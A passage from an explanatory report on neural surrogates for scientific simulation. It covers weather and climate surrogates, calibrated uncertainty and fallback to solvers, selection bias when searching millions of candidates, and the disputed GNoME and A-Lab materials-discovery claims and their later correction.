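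The researchers trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a standard set of equations, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained twelve networks of the same design, with and without the fast variables, at three time steps, and either forward or backward in time. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals behaved like weather surrogates in that they forecast well, could predict the past, and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on every variable at the solver's own time step behaved much more like the solver. Small differences grew rapidly and backward predictions blew up, but these networks' forecast errors for the slow variables were about seven times as large.

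All twelve networks learned by minimising squared error, so predicting the average cannot be the main reason the butterfly effect is missing. This does not contradict the replies to Zhang and colleagues, which attributed overly weak forecast extremes to averaging.

Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its developers released four networks, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With the 1-hour network, small differences grew much faster and spread from small scales to large ones, as they do in a physics-based model. But its forecasts remained skilful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that this rapid growth is the real butterfly effect. ERA5 leaves out the smallest scales, and the 1-hour network generated more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains.

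Some of the lost skill may come from the longer rollout. The 24-hour network reaches 9.3 days in about 9 steps, while the 1-hour network needs 48 steps to reach 2.0 days, and every step can add an error. The Lorenz experiment is better evidence for the team's explanation because they could add the fast variables without changing the time step.

Slow error growth is useful in a forecast a few days ahead, but it may do more harm in a climate surrogate, where small processes missing from the data can have large effects over decades.

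### Testing climate surrogates on the distant past

Researchers can check a weather surrogate against thousands of past days. But a climate surrogate is meant for conditions that have not occurred yet, such as the ocean in 2100 with more carbon dioxide in the air, so there are no measurements of those conditions to check it against. Good results on recent decades are only partial evidence of how it will perform, because those decades cover a narrow range of climates. Researchers therefore test climate surrogates against solver simulations of other climates. These tests are verification in the sense used earlier, so they cannot show whether the solver is right.

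*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (Subel and Zanna, 2026) tests an ocean surrogate on the climate of 6,000 years ago, when differences in the Earth's orbit changed the strength and timing of the seasons. Subel and Zanna trained the surrogate on about 290 years of a pre-industrial simulation by the climate solver CESM2. They then gave it the surface heat and winds from a CESM2 simulation of the climate 6,000 years ago and compared its ocean with the solver's.

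The test uses this period because it combines a new pattern of heating with familiar temperatures and salinities. In each region, at most 0.01% of the values fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a standard simulation of global warming. A surrogate that fails this test is unlikely to be reliable in a warmer climate, but one that passes could still fail there.

The surrogate got many patterns right but made the changes too weak. In the upper Pacific, its change in the seasonal temperature range correlated with the solver's at 0.87 but had only 66% of the amplitude. When Subel and Zanna trained one surrogate on each climate and ran each in its own, the difference between the two correlated with the solver's change at 0.99 and had 103% of its amplitude. The weakness therefore came from moving a surrogate to an unfamiliar climate. The first surrogate's long-term temperature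 change had 62% of the solver's amplitude in the Pacific and 33% in the Indian Ocean. Between depths of 200 and 1,000 metres, its global pattern had almost no correlation with the solver's (0.01).

Part of the surrogate's success near the surface comes from its inputs, because the surface heat and winds already reflect the new climate. To measure this effect, the researchers trained a similar network on those inputs alone, without information about the state of the ocean. For the long-term change in the tropical Pacific, this network's correlation was 0.77, higher than the surrogate's 0.64, though its response was weaker and too shallow. For the change in the seasons, its correlation was only 0.27, so the seasonal result is much better evidence that the surrogate had learned how the ocean works.

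Subel and Zanna compared versions of the surrogate saved at different stages of training and found that a version's error on ordinary test data did not predict how well it responded to the new climate. The response of the surrogate trained on the pre-industrial climate got worse late in training. One likely reason is that the surrogate was scored during training on rollouts of at most eight months, while the experiments on the long-term response ran for 150 years.

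Developers usually keep the version with the lowest test error, which here could be one that responds poorly. Subel and Zanna could choose an earlier version because they had the solver's result for the new climate. A developer using a surrogate in place of such a simulation would not have that result.

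## Uncertainty estimates and returning to the original solver

Many surrogates return an error estimate with each prediction, which helps users who have no solver result for comparison. A program can turn that estimate into an error bar, or use it to decide when to discard the prediction and run the solver instead. Both uses work only if the estimate is large when the error is large.

### How a surrogate estimates its own error

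A Gaussian process is a surrogate with a built-in error estimate. Giacomini and Díez explain that it treats the unknown output at every input as a normally distributed random variable. The user supplies the training runs and a rule for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, based on the distance between the inputs. The method returns a prediction and a standard deviation.

Suppose there is one training run, with output x₁, and that outputs vary around zero with a standard deviation of s. Let the correlation at distance d be ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is a length scale. The prediction is then ρx₁, and its standard deviation is

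s √(1 − ρ²).

This is zero at the training run and rises to s far away from it. The formula does not contain x₁, so the error bar depends only on where the training runs lie and on s and ℓ, which users normally estimate from the data. If ℓ is too long, the error bar is too small. At d = 0.5, a length scale of 1 gives a standard deviation of 0.47s, but if the true length scale is 0.25, the typical error is 1.24s, or 2.6 times as large. The estimated ℓ can be too long when an output varies gently over most of its range and abruptly in one part, for example near a shock wave.

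The usual method for neural networks is an ensemble. Developers train several networks from different random starting values or on different samples of the data, give them all the same input, and use the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty. Like the disagreement between the five waveform models, this spread doesn't include any error the networks share. If their predictions scatter by 1 unit around a value that is 3 units too low, the estimated uncertainty is 1 unit but the shared error is 3, and adding more networks doesn't change this. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, complain that physicists often report this spread as the uncertainty without calibrating it. Calibrated 90% intervals contain the truth about 90% of the time.

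A less demanding option is to run one network on many slightly altered inputs. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three weather surrogates, but the resulting ensembles did worse than a surrogate trained to give probabilities.

A program can also measure how far a new input lies from the nearest training input. This needs no extra networks, but it gives a distance rather than an error, so someone has to choose a cut-off. It underestimates the risk of error where a small change in input changes the physics. For a surrogate trained on steady cylinder wakes at Reynolds numbers up to 45, an input of 50 would count as close to the training data, although vortex shedding starts at about 47.

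*Hybrid Neural World Models* (Lakshmanan and Chopra, 2026) compared several warning signals on three systems: an oscillating chemical reaction, a gas with shock waves and a bouncing ball. The paper's own signal uses a surrogate that can jump ahead by different amounts of time. The surrogate predicts the state at time T in one jump, then again in two jumps of T/2. In the real system both routes must lead to the same state, so the difference between the two predictions serves as the warning.

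They scored each signal by the chance that a prediction from the worst quarter gets a stronger warning than one from the rest, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On ordinary test data, their signal averaged 0.82, a network trained to predict the error 0.78, and an ensemble of three networks 0.77. These differences are small, given that each test had fewer than about 100 cases. Adding noise to the input scored only 0.09 to 0.38 on the gas, so predictions from the worst quarter usually got weaker warnings than the rest.

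### Split conformal prediction

A signal that ranks predictions well can still give error bars of the wrong size. Split conformal prediction sets the size from errors that the surrogate has actually made. It works with any surrogate:

1. Set aside n calibration cases that played no part in training, and choose a coverage, such as 90%.
2. Run the surrogate on each case and record the absolute error |x − S(μ)|.
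3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. Multiply n + 1 by the coverage, round up to a whole number k, and let q be the k-th smallest error.
5. For each new input, report the interval S(μ) ± q.

With 99 calibration cases and 90% coverage, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the interval extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest error. If that error is 2.4 newtons and the surrogate predicts a drag of 50 newtons, the interval runs from 47.6 to 52.4 newtons.

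If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 known ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true value whenever the new error is among the 90 smallest, which has a probability of 90%. This holds for any surrogate and any shape of error distribution.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. A small set also limits the coverage a user can request. With 99 cases, a finite interval can guarantee at most 99%, and only if its width is based on the largest error in the set.

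The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails for record-breaking weather. It also fails when the calibration cases are snapshots from a single simulation and the surrogate will run on others, so the calibration set, like the test set, should consist of whole held-out simulations.

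The loss of coverage can be large. Suppose the errors are normally distributed, so the 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way. If errors are twice as large under new conditions, the same interval, which the program still reports as 90%, contains the true value only 59% of the time. If they are three times as large, coverage falls to 42%.

Coverage can also be poor for an important group of cases even when nothing has changed. If 90% of flows are smooth and easy to predict and 10% contain shocks, intervals that cover every smooth flow and no flow with a shock still have 90% coverage. Locally adaptive versions address this by widening the interval for cases that a separate estimate rates as difficult. The overall guarantee holds even if that estimate is useless, but then the wrong intervals are widened. In Lakshmanan and Chopra's comparison, the adaptive intervals scored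 only 0.47 to 0.59 at picking out bad predictions for the bouncing ball.

### Checking inferred physical parameters

Scientists often use surrogates to infer physical parameters from measurements, as when astronomers infer black-hole masses from a signal. Even a good uncertainty interval for the surrogate's output does not directly give the uncertainty in the inferred parameter. If the output changes by only 0.1 when the parameter changes by 1, an output error of 0.1 shifts the inferred parameter by 1.

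In simulation-based inference, researchers draw many parameter values θ, run the simulator to get an output x for each, and train a network on the pairs. As Trivedi and Nord describe, the network can directly learn the posterior, the probability of each parameter value given x. Once trained, it analyses a new measurement almost instantly.

Simulation-based calibration tests whether these posteriors have the right width:

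1. Draw a true value θ* from the prior, the distribution of plausible values before any measurement.
2. Run the simulator with θ* to produce an artificial measurement.
3. Give the measurement to the network and draw 99 values from its posterior.
4. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than θ*. The count is a whole number from 0 to 99.
5. Repeat for perhaps 1,000 true values and plot how often each count occurs.

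If the posteriors are correct, θ* is one more draw from the same distribution, so all 100 counts are equally likely and the plot is flat. Overconfident posteriors are too narrow, so the true value falls near or beyond their edges too often, and the plot rises at both ends. If a network's posteriors have half the true standard deviation, about 41% of the counts land in the five lowest and five highest places, instead of 10%. A plot that slopes to one side indicates bias.

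A network that ignores the measurement and always returns the prior passes the test, because θ* and the 99 values then come from the same distribution. Researchers therefore also need to check that the posteriors become narrower when the data are informative. Like other forms of verification, the test cannot detect errors in the simulator.

In *A Trust Crisis in Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) tested the main methods on a set of benchmark problems and found that all of them could produce overconfident posteriors. They did not estimate what share of published analyses were wrong. Averaging several networks made the posteriors more reliable. Some of the same researchers later added a term to the training objective that favours more cautious posteriors.

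### What fallback saves

Fallback means running the surrogate when its estimated error is below a threshold and the solver when it is above. Let the surrogate be s times faster than the solver, and let f be the fraction of calls that go back to the solver. If every call runs the surrogate first, the average time per call, measured in solver runs, is 1/s + f. The overall speed-up is therefore

1 / (1/s + f).

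A surrogate that is 100 times faster than the solver but returns to it for 10% of calls gives an overall speed-up of 1/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9. The solver takes up most of the remaining time, so a faster surrogate hardly helps. A surrogate 1,000 times faster gives a speed-up of only 9.9, and none can exceed 10 at this fallback rate. Halving the fallback rate to 5% raises the speed-up of the 100-times-faster surrogate to about 17. If the warning signal comes from an ensemble of five such networks, the surrogate takes five times as long to run, which lowers the speed-up at a 10% fallback rate from 9 to 6.7.

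Lakshmanan and Chopra sent the quarter of cases with the strongest warnings to the solver. This kept a speed-up of about 3 and cut the average error by 43% to 52%, roughly double the 25% or so that sending a random quarter would have achieved.

Switching between networks and the solver can distort a simulation, and it can save less time than expected. In *Will it blend?*, Tynes, Chard and colleagues (2025) simulated 63 silicon atoms at 800 kelvin. They used density functional theory as the solver and disagreement between two networks as the warning. The networks were about 20 times faster than the solver, and the program used the solver for at least 20% of steps. The formula gives a speed-up of 4 for those figures, but the team measured 1.57. The 1,024 solver steps they ran first to collect training data may explain much of the gap.

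The simulation got the density almost exactly right, at 2.163 grams per cubic centimetre compared with 2.166 for the solver alone. But its volume oscillated about every 10 femtoseconds, which did not happen with the solver alone. Each switch changed the forces abruptly, and the material kept oscillating afterwards. The team fixed this by blending the two sets of forces over several steps. This reduced the error in quantities that depend on the motion from as much as 80% to within 5%, and the speed-up was still about 1.5 times.

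Choosing the threshold involves a similar compromise. *Autonomous atomistic-continuum coupling through uncertainty-aware active learning* (2026) describes a surrogate that models chemical reactions on a surface and learns during the simulation. The paper reports that a lower threshold required more atomistic runs early on, while a higher one caused larger oscillations in the results.

### Lawrence Livermore's AMS

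The Autonomous Multiscale Simulation project (AMS) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses fallback inside very large simulations. A simulation of a whole device cannot resolve individual atoms or grains, so it calls a subscale code at every time step and mesh point to calculate quantities such as the material's response. These calls quickly take up most of the running time. A surrogate could replace them, but the laboratory warns that its silent failures could corrupt the whole result.

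Bremer (2023), in *Autonomous Multiscale Simulations*, laid out the design while it was still in progress:

1. The main simulation passes the inputs for its mesh points to AMS instead of to the subscale code.
2. AMS rates its confidence in the surrogate for each input, either by the distance from the training data or with DeltaUQ, a method that estimates the uncertainty of a single network.
3. The surrogate handles the inputs rated as reliable, and the original subscale code handles the others.
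4. AMS gathers the outputs and returns them to the main simulation.
5. New results from the subscale code go through a filter based on their similarity to existing data and then into a database, from which a separate program retrains the surrogate.

AMS also has to spread the calls to the original code across processors, because unfamiliar inputs tend to occur together, for instance along a shock front. If 10% of the mesh points need the original code and all of them sit on the same 10% of processors, those processors take as long as they did before, the others wait for them, and the speed-up of 9 disappears.

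The laboratory says that the National Ignition Facility has used AMS to model radiation transport and the behaviour of energetic materials such as the explosive TATB. Bhatia, Patki and colleagues (2023) released the software as the *Autonomous MultiScale Library*. Bremer's slides and the laboratory's description explain how the system works, but neither gives a speed-up, an error or a fallback rate to show how well it performs.

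### A hybrid solver with a residual threshold

Roy, Nayak and Goswami (2025), in *ANCHOR*, published such figures for a smaller system. Their warning signal is the residual, which is what remains when one puts the surrogate's output into the governing equation. An exact solution leaves zero. The program divides the size of the residual by the size of the solution to get r at each step, and then updates a running estimate η:

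ηₜ = a rₜ + (1 − a) ηₜ₋₁.

When a is small, earlier steps influence the estimate for longer, so it responds to accumulated error and not to a single bad step. When η passes a threshold, the original solver runs for a fixed number of steps, such as ten, and then the surrogate resumes. The threshold falls during the run because the solutions in these problems shrink with time.

The table shows the running times in seconds for one example of each problem, and the approximate reduction in error compared with the surrogate alone.

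| Problem | Solver | Surrogate | Hybrid | Speed-up of hybrid over solver | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation, 2D | 7.9 | 0.14 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Allen–Cahn (phase separation), 2D | 3.2 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 33% |
| Cahn–Hilliard (phase separation), 2D | 12.4 | 0.38 | 8.9 | 1.4 | 75% |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow), 2D | 1,488 | 0.90 | 817 | 1.8 | 67% |
| Heat conduction, 3D | 2.7 | 0.18 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 55% |

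On the one-dimensional Burgers' equation, the hybrid was slower than the solver, taking 0.22 seconds against 0.15. For Navier–Stokes, the surrogate alone was about 1,660 times faster than the solver, but the hybrid was only 1.8 times faster. By the formula above, these speedups imply a fallback rate of about 55%. Roy and colleagues report the number of solver calls instead of a rate. With the setting they used for this flow, two calls cut the peak error by 67%. With a threshold that fell faster, four calls cut it by 91%.

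They also report correlations of about 0.99 between η and the true error in their examples, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. For Navier–Stokes they set a to 0.001, which makes η almost a running total of the residuals over the 150 steps. η therefore rises throughout the run, as the surrogate's error generally does, and any two steadily rising curves correlate strongly. A better test would check whether η is higher in runs where the surrogate's error is larger.

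The solver begins each correction from the surrogate's wrong state, so it can reduce the existing error only if the system damps differences between states. Roy and colleagues tested only dissipative systems, where effects such as friction and diffusion do this. In a chaotic system where differences grow by 5% per step, ten steps of a perfect solver would enlarge the existing error by 63%. Even in the dissipative systems they tested, the solver could not keep the error bounded with surrogates that predict the next state directly, but it could with surrogates that predict the rate of change and leave the time-stepping to a standard numerical method.

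A simpler scheme alternates between the surrogate and the original solver on a fixed schedule, for example 90 surrogate steps and then 10 solver steps. *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026) argues that the solver steps also restore fine detail that surrogates tend to lose. A fixed schedule needs no warning signal, but it uses the solver just as often when the surrogate is accurate as when it is failing.

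### Confident errors

Fallback cannot correct a prediction that is wrong but has a low estimated error, because the program never sends it to the solver. Suppose 5% of a surrogate's predictions are bad and the warning signal catches 80% of them. The bad predictions it misses, 1% of the total, go into the simulation. If the simulation calls the surrogate at a million mesh points in each time step, it receives 10,000 bad values per step.

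Lakshmanan and Chopra tested their signal on a bouncing ball, changing gravity and the bounciness of the walls far beyond the training range. At one prediction length, the signal scored 0.44, slightly worse than chance. Retraining from different random starts gave the same result. The main error was miscounting the bounces, which did not make the one-jump and two-jump predictions disagree more.

In another of their experiments, such a signal failed completely. They trained networks only to make the two predictions agree, without using the solver's answers. The disagreement fell by a factor of about a million, but the error did not improve. The networks had learned to return their input unchanged, which makes the predictions agree perfectly but ignores the physics.

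*Error-Conditioned Neural Solvers* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that predictions with low residuals can still be inaccurate in ill-conditioned systems, where some large changes in the solution barely change the residual. For a linear system Ax = b, an error e in the solution leaves a residual of Ae. If A shrinks one direction by a factor of 1,000, an error of 1 in that direction leaves a residual of only 0.001, so a check with a threshold of 0.01 would accept the prediction.

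One way to find confident errors is to run the solver on a random sample of accepted predictions, regardless of the warning signal. Tynes and colleagues built such random calls into their program. A small random check corrects few errors but gives a rough estimate of how many remain, as with the sample of machine exclusions that Zabaleta and Lin rechecked.

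## Searching millions of candidates with a surrogate

A surrogate that takes milliseconds per prediction lets researchers score millions of candidate materials, molecules or designs and then test only the best few. But a candidate can rank near the top because it is good or because its predicted score is too high, so overestimates are more common among the top candidates than in the whole pool. A surrogate with a small average error can therefore still lead researchers to poor candidates.

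### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose a surrogate scores 10,000 candidates, half worth 1 and half worth 0. It gets every value right except for one worthless candidate, which it scores at 1.1. Its R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain, is 1 − 1.1²/2,500 ≈ 0.9995, yet a search for the best candidate picks the worthless one. Ma and Zhao use this construction in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (preprint, August 2026) to prove that even a surrogate with a nearly perfect R² can make the worst possible choice. Conversely, a surrogate that multiplies every true value by ten has a terrible R² but always picks the best candidate.

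Ordinary random errors have a milder version of this effect. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors, which average zero, and N the number of candidates. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the expected over-prediction at the winner is at most

2σ√(ln N),

even if the errors are correlated. If the errors are independent and normal and all the candidates are equally good, it is at least

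(1 − 1/e) σ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N).

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/N, which is 4.75 for a million candidates. Each candidate has a 1/N chance of an error larger than σ times this value. The chance that at least one of the N candidates has such an error is always more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

With σ = 25 meV per atom, similar to the average error of a good universal interatomic potential, the two bounds for a million candidates are about 75 and 186 meV per atom. The exact expectation for independent normal errors is about 120. An error of that size can easily make an unstable compound look stable. The effect grows slowly with the size of the search. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises the upper bound by only 41%, while doubling σ doubles it.

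The effect is smaller when the candidates really differ. If their true values are also normal, with a standard deviation of s, and independent of the errors, the expected over-prediction for a million candidates is

4.86 σ² / √(s² + σ²).

With σ = 25 and s = 100, this is about 30 meV per atom, and the winner is still far better than the average candidate. With s = 25, it is about 86 meV per atom, and half of the winner's apparent advantage is error. Selection therefore introduces the most error when the candidates are nearly equal.

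Researchers who keep every candidate above a cut-off may also find that most of them are unstable. Suppose 1% of a million candidates are stable, and the surrogate accepts 90% of the stable ones and 5% of the others. It accepts 9,000 stable candidates and 49,500 unstable ones, so about 15% of the accepted candidates are stable.

### Separating proposal from confirmation

Ma and Zhao propose that a search program may use predictions freely to decide what to try next, and even to train new surrogates. But it should use only real evaluations, such as experiments or solver runs, to rule out a candidate, stop the search or report a result.

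They prove that under this rule the confirmed conclusions are correct with the stated probability however bad the surrogate is, even if someone designed it to mislead. A bad surrogate does waste evaluations.

The guarantee can fail completely if a program treats predictions as measurements. Suppose a surrogate wrongly rates candidate B above candidate A, and the program records 100 of the surrogate's predictions for B as independent experiments. The calculated uncertainty in B's value shrinks tenfold, and the program can conclude with high confidence that B is better although nobody has tested either candidate. Ma and Zhao construct a case in which such a program picks the wrong candidate every time. They do not rule out using predictions for confirmation in other ways, for example with error bars calibrated on real evaluations.

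The proof assumes that the real evaluations are right on average. If the "real" evaluation comes from a solver with a systematic error, or from a program that misreads a measurement, the rule does not protect against that error.

### Auditing the winners

Before trusting a surrogate to choose candidates, researchers can audit it by comparing some of its predictions with real evaluations. The obvious audit takes candidates at random. If it finds that the surrogate seriously overrates a fraction p of them, the chance that the winner among N candidates is one of these can be as high as

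1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.1% and N = 1,000, that is 63%. Researchers would need roughly 60,000 random checks without a failure to show that p is below about 0.005%, the level needed to guarantee that fewer than 5% of winners fail.

Auditing the winners directly takes far fewer evaluations. In each round, the researchers draw a new pool of candidates of the size they plan to search, let the surrogate pick a winner, and evaluate only that winner. If 5% of winners failed, the chance that 59 in a row would pass is 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%. So if 59 winners all pass, the researchers can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 1%, they need 299 winners in a row to pass.

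The 59 winners must each come from a separate pool, rather than being the top 59 entries of a single list, and the pools must be drawn from the same source as the candidates in the real search. The result applies only to that trained surrogate, so the researchers must repeat the audit if they retrain it or change how they generate candidates.

This audit shows whether winners are about as good as predicted, but not whether the surrogate missed something better. Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, any audit of missed candidates needs a number of evaluations proportional to N. In their simulations with pools of 100 and an allowed failure rate of 10%, about 250 evaluations were enough to show that winners were about as good as predicted. Showing that the surrogate had not missed a clearly better candidate took at least 5,990 evaluations.

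### Tests on 432 surrogates

Ma and Zhao tested these ideas on three searches where they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involved choosing the settings of a standard machine-learning method, and the third used 15,625 neural-network designs with known accuracies. They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, half of them trained only on the poorer half of the candidates. For each surrogate, they measured how far its top picks from pools of 100 candidates fell short of the best candidate in each pool.

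They then checked which test scores ranked the surrogates in the same order as this shortfall. In each round, their audit statistic compares a winner with one new random candidate, and it counts how often the new candidate is clearly better. With many thousands of rounds, its rank correlation with the shortfall was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. For R², the correlation was 0.59 to 0.80 in the two searches for settings, but only 0.33 to 0.38 for the neural networks.

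Ma and Zhao acknowledge that the comparison favors the audit, because with so many rounds it almost measures the shortfall directly. With 120 rounds, a more realistic number, the audit's correlation fell to between 0.80 and 0.94, still better than R²'s in every case.

Random checks of a surrogate can mislead. Two surrogates built the same way seriously overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of random candidates, so they would look nearly the same in a random audit. But in pools of 1,000, none of the first surrogate's winners were seriously overrated, while all of the second's were. Ma and Zhao found the same weakness in split conformal prediction, which they used to set lower limits on candidates' values that should have failed at most 20% of the time. The guarantee held for random candidates, but the limits failed for up to 99% of winners.

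Audited surrogates also reduced the number of evaluations needed. Finding network designs in the top 1% took 25 times fewer evaluations when the researchers checked only the surrogate's top-ranked designs than when they tested designs at random. Including the 320 evaluations used for training and auditing, the reduction was 14-fold for a search that needed 100 designs and 6-fold for one that needed 25. In one of the other searches, a surrogate that proposed candidates for real evaluation reached the target quality in 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. When the researchers instead trusted a surrogate trained on the poorer candidates and skipped the checks, the actual score was 0.34, below the predicted 0.43.

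These savings were measured against random search, and Ma and Zhao say that a smarter search without a surrogate could close part of the gap. They also prove that a surrogate saves nothing when the goal is to confirm the best item on a fixed list and evaluating one item gives no information about the others. Proving that a choice was near-best took an average of 480,555 evaluations for a list of 1,152 settings. The guarantees cover single choices, not sequences in which one wrong choice affects the next. All three searches involved tuning machine-learning models, so similar results have yet to be shown in chemistry and materials. The code for the experiments was not yet public.

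### GNoME's predicted crystals

The best-known search of this kind is GNoME, a Google DeepMind project. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a tenfold improvement in the efficiency of materials discovery. Neural networks picked promising crystals from a very large set of candidates, and DFT calculations then gave their energies. A compound counts as stable, or on the convex hull, if no combination of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team reported 2.2 million structures below the previous hull and listed 384,870 of them as stable.

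GNoME broadly followed Ma and Zhao's rule, using DFT as the real evaluation. But these calculations describe ordered crystals at absolute zero, with each element in its own fixed positions. In a furnace, similar elements often swap places at random, because disorder lowers the free energy at high temperature. In magnesium nickel oxide, Mg₃NiO₄, fully random mixing of magnesium and nickel lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom at 1,000 °C. An ordered version would need an energy at least that much lower than the disordered one to remain stable.

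In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), both experimental chemists, examined GNoME's predictions and found many crystals in which elements too similar to stay apart had separate positions. One example contains terbium and samarium, whose ions have the same charge and similar radii (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). If the two elements were mixed, the crystal would have the same structure as a known lanthanum compound.

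They also compared the symmetry of the predicted crystals with that of crystals in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known inorganic crystals. Artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types on GNoME's list, which make up about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of the crystals. This is strong evidence that the ordering problem affects much of the list, because it doesn't depend on a few chosen examples. Another 41,667 entries, or 11%, contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which limits their practical use.

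Cheetham and Seshadri matched all ten of the entries they picked at random to known structures, usually ones of higher symmetry. A sample of ten is too small to rule out a large number of new structures. If 26% of the list were new, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in ten. A new composition with a known structure can also be a new compound, if it is more than a random mixture of known compounds. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to include some truly novel compounds and considered the overall compositions credible, but they had not yet found a strikingly novel compound.

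### The A-Lab's claimed discoveries

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that Cheetham and Seshadri's critique covers GNoME's calculated list, not the laboratory work published alongside it. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. The A-Lab mixes and heats powders using recipes that a model derives from published papers, then measures how the product scatters X-rays. The team originally reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

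The robots worked well, with mechanical and communication faults occurring at an average rate of about 3.9% over a year and a half and 2,455 samples, but there were problems in determining what they had made.

A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on its structure, producing a diffraction pattern. One machine-learning model identified the compounds in each sample from this pattern. A second program then performed Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. The team trained this program on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds, although the A-Lab's targets contained 33 elements. Training rewarded a close match, but that alone cannot show that a sample is a new compound if a known one fits equally well.

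*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined all 43 products in the A-Lab paper, including partial successes and two compounds that had needed human help. It concluded that none were new. It also found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and several problems with some of them.

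| Problem | Compounds, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| Very poor match to the measured pattern | 18 |
| The structure used for the match differs from the one predicted | 8 |
| Compound already in the ICSD | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear example. If its magnesium and nickel were ordered, the diffraction pattern would have an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, but the peak was missing. The repeat distance in the crystal also pointed to a random mixture, a kind of material chemists had studied for years. This distance falls from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's value was 4.203, about a quarter of the way, as expected for a mixture with one nickel atom to every three of magnesium.

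Only one of the 36, CaFe₂P₂O₉, had none of the four problems. The A-Lab's first recipes for it failed because they formed two very stable phosphates that barely reacted further. The program then tried other starting materials, found a route through a more reactive intermediate, and obtained the compound with a yield of 75%. Mineralogists described the same compound as a natural mineral in 2023, but the A-Lab team had already submitted its paper and could hardly have known about it. The synthesis is good evidence that the laboratory can learn from failed recipes.

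The A-Lab's errors began with predictions that the atoms would be ordered, and two later steps that should have caught the errors did not. The automated reading of the diffraction patterns accepted poor matches and did not establish whether the atoms were ordered. To test for novelty, the team took its targets from compounds that the Materials Project marked as "theoretical", meaning absent from the ICSD. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the ICSD leaves out many known compounds, so an ordered version of a known disordered compound could count as new.

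Ma and Zhao cite the A-Lab as a warning about trusting a surrogate's top choices, but its errors came mostly from a systematic gap in the calculations rather than from random errors at the top of a ranking. The size of the search probably made this worse, since a single disordered alloy can have many ordered versions, and each one that falls just below the hull counts as another discovery.

### The correction

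Outside chemists from Princeton and University College London caught the problems after the A-Lab paper had passed peer review. Their preprint, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis*, appeared on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the A-Lab paper. *Nature* published a correction in 2026.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues largely conceded the point about novelty in *Author Correction*. They explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and the word no longer appears in the title. They removed one of the 41 compounds because it had mistakenly been in the training data. After re-analysing the patterns of the other 40 by hand, they confirmed 36 and called 4 inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%, compared with the original 71%.

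The two sides still seem to disagree widely about identification, since the authors stand by 36 of 40 results and the critics found problems with 35 of 36. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, point out that the correction includes partly disordered versions of the targets. By that standard, a random mixture of magnesium and nickel oxides can count as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call it a known material.

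Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the diffraction data from published figures, and did not claim that their matches were definitive. The A-Lab team had the original data, and reviewers assessed its new analysis, but the team was judging its own work. The corrected count is reasonable evidence that the A-Lab often makes something close to its target, but it does not support the original claim that the laboratory discovered dozens of new materials.

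### How often predicted compounds form

Di Gianluca and colleagues defined success more strictly in their own experiments, where a prediction succeeded only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 three-element compounds from three large DFT databases, all predicted to be stable or nearly so, and tried to make them by melting the elements together with an electric arc.

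| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Ordered structure predicted to be stable | 6 |
| Different ordered structure with the same composition | 2 |
| Disordered version of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Other disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate compounds | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

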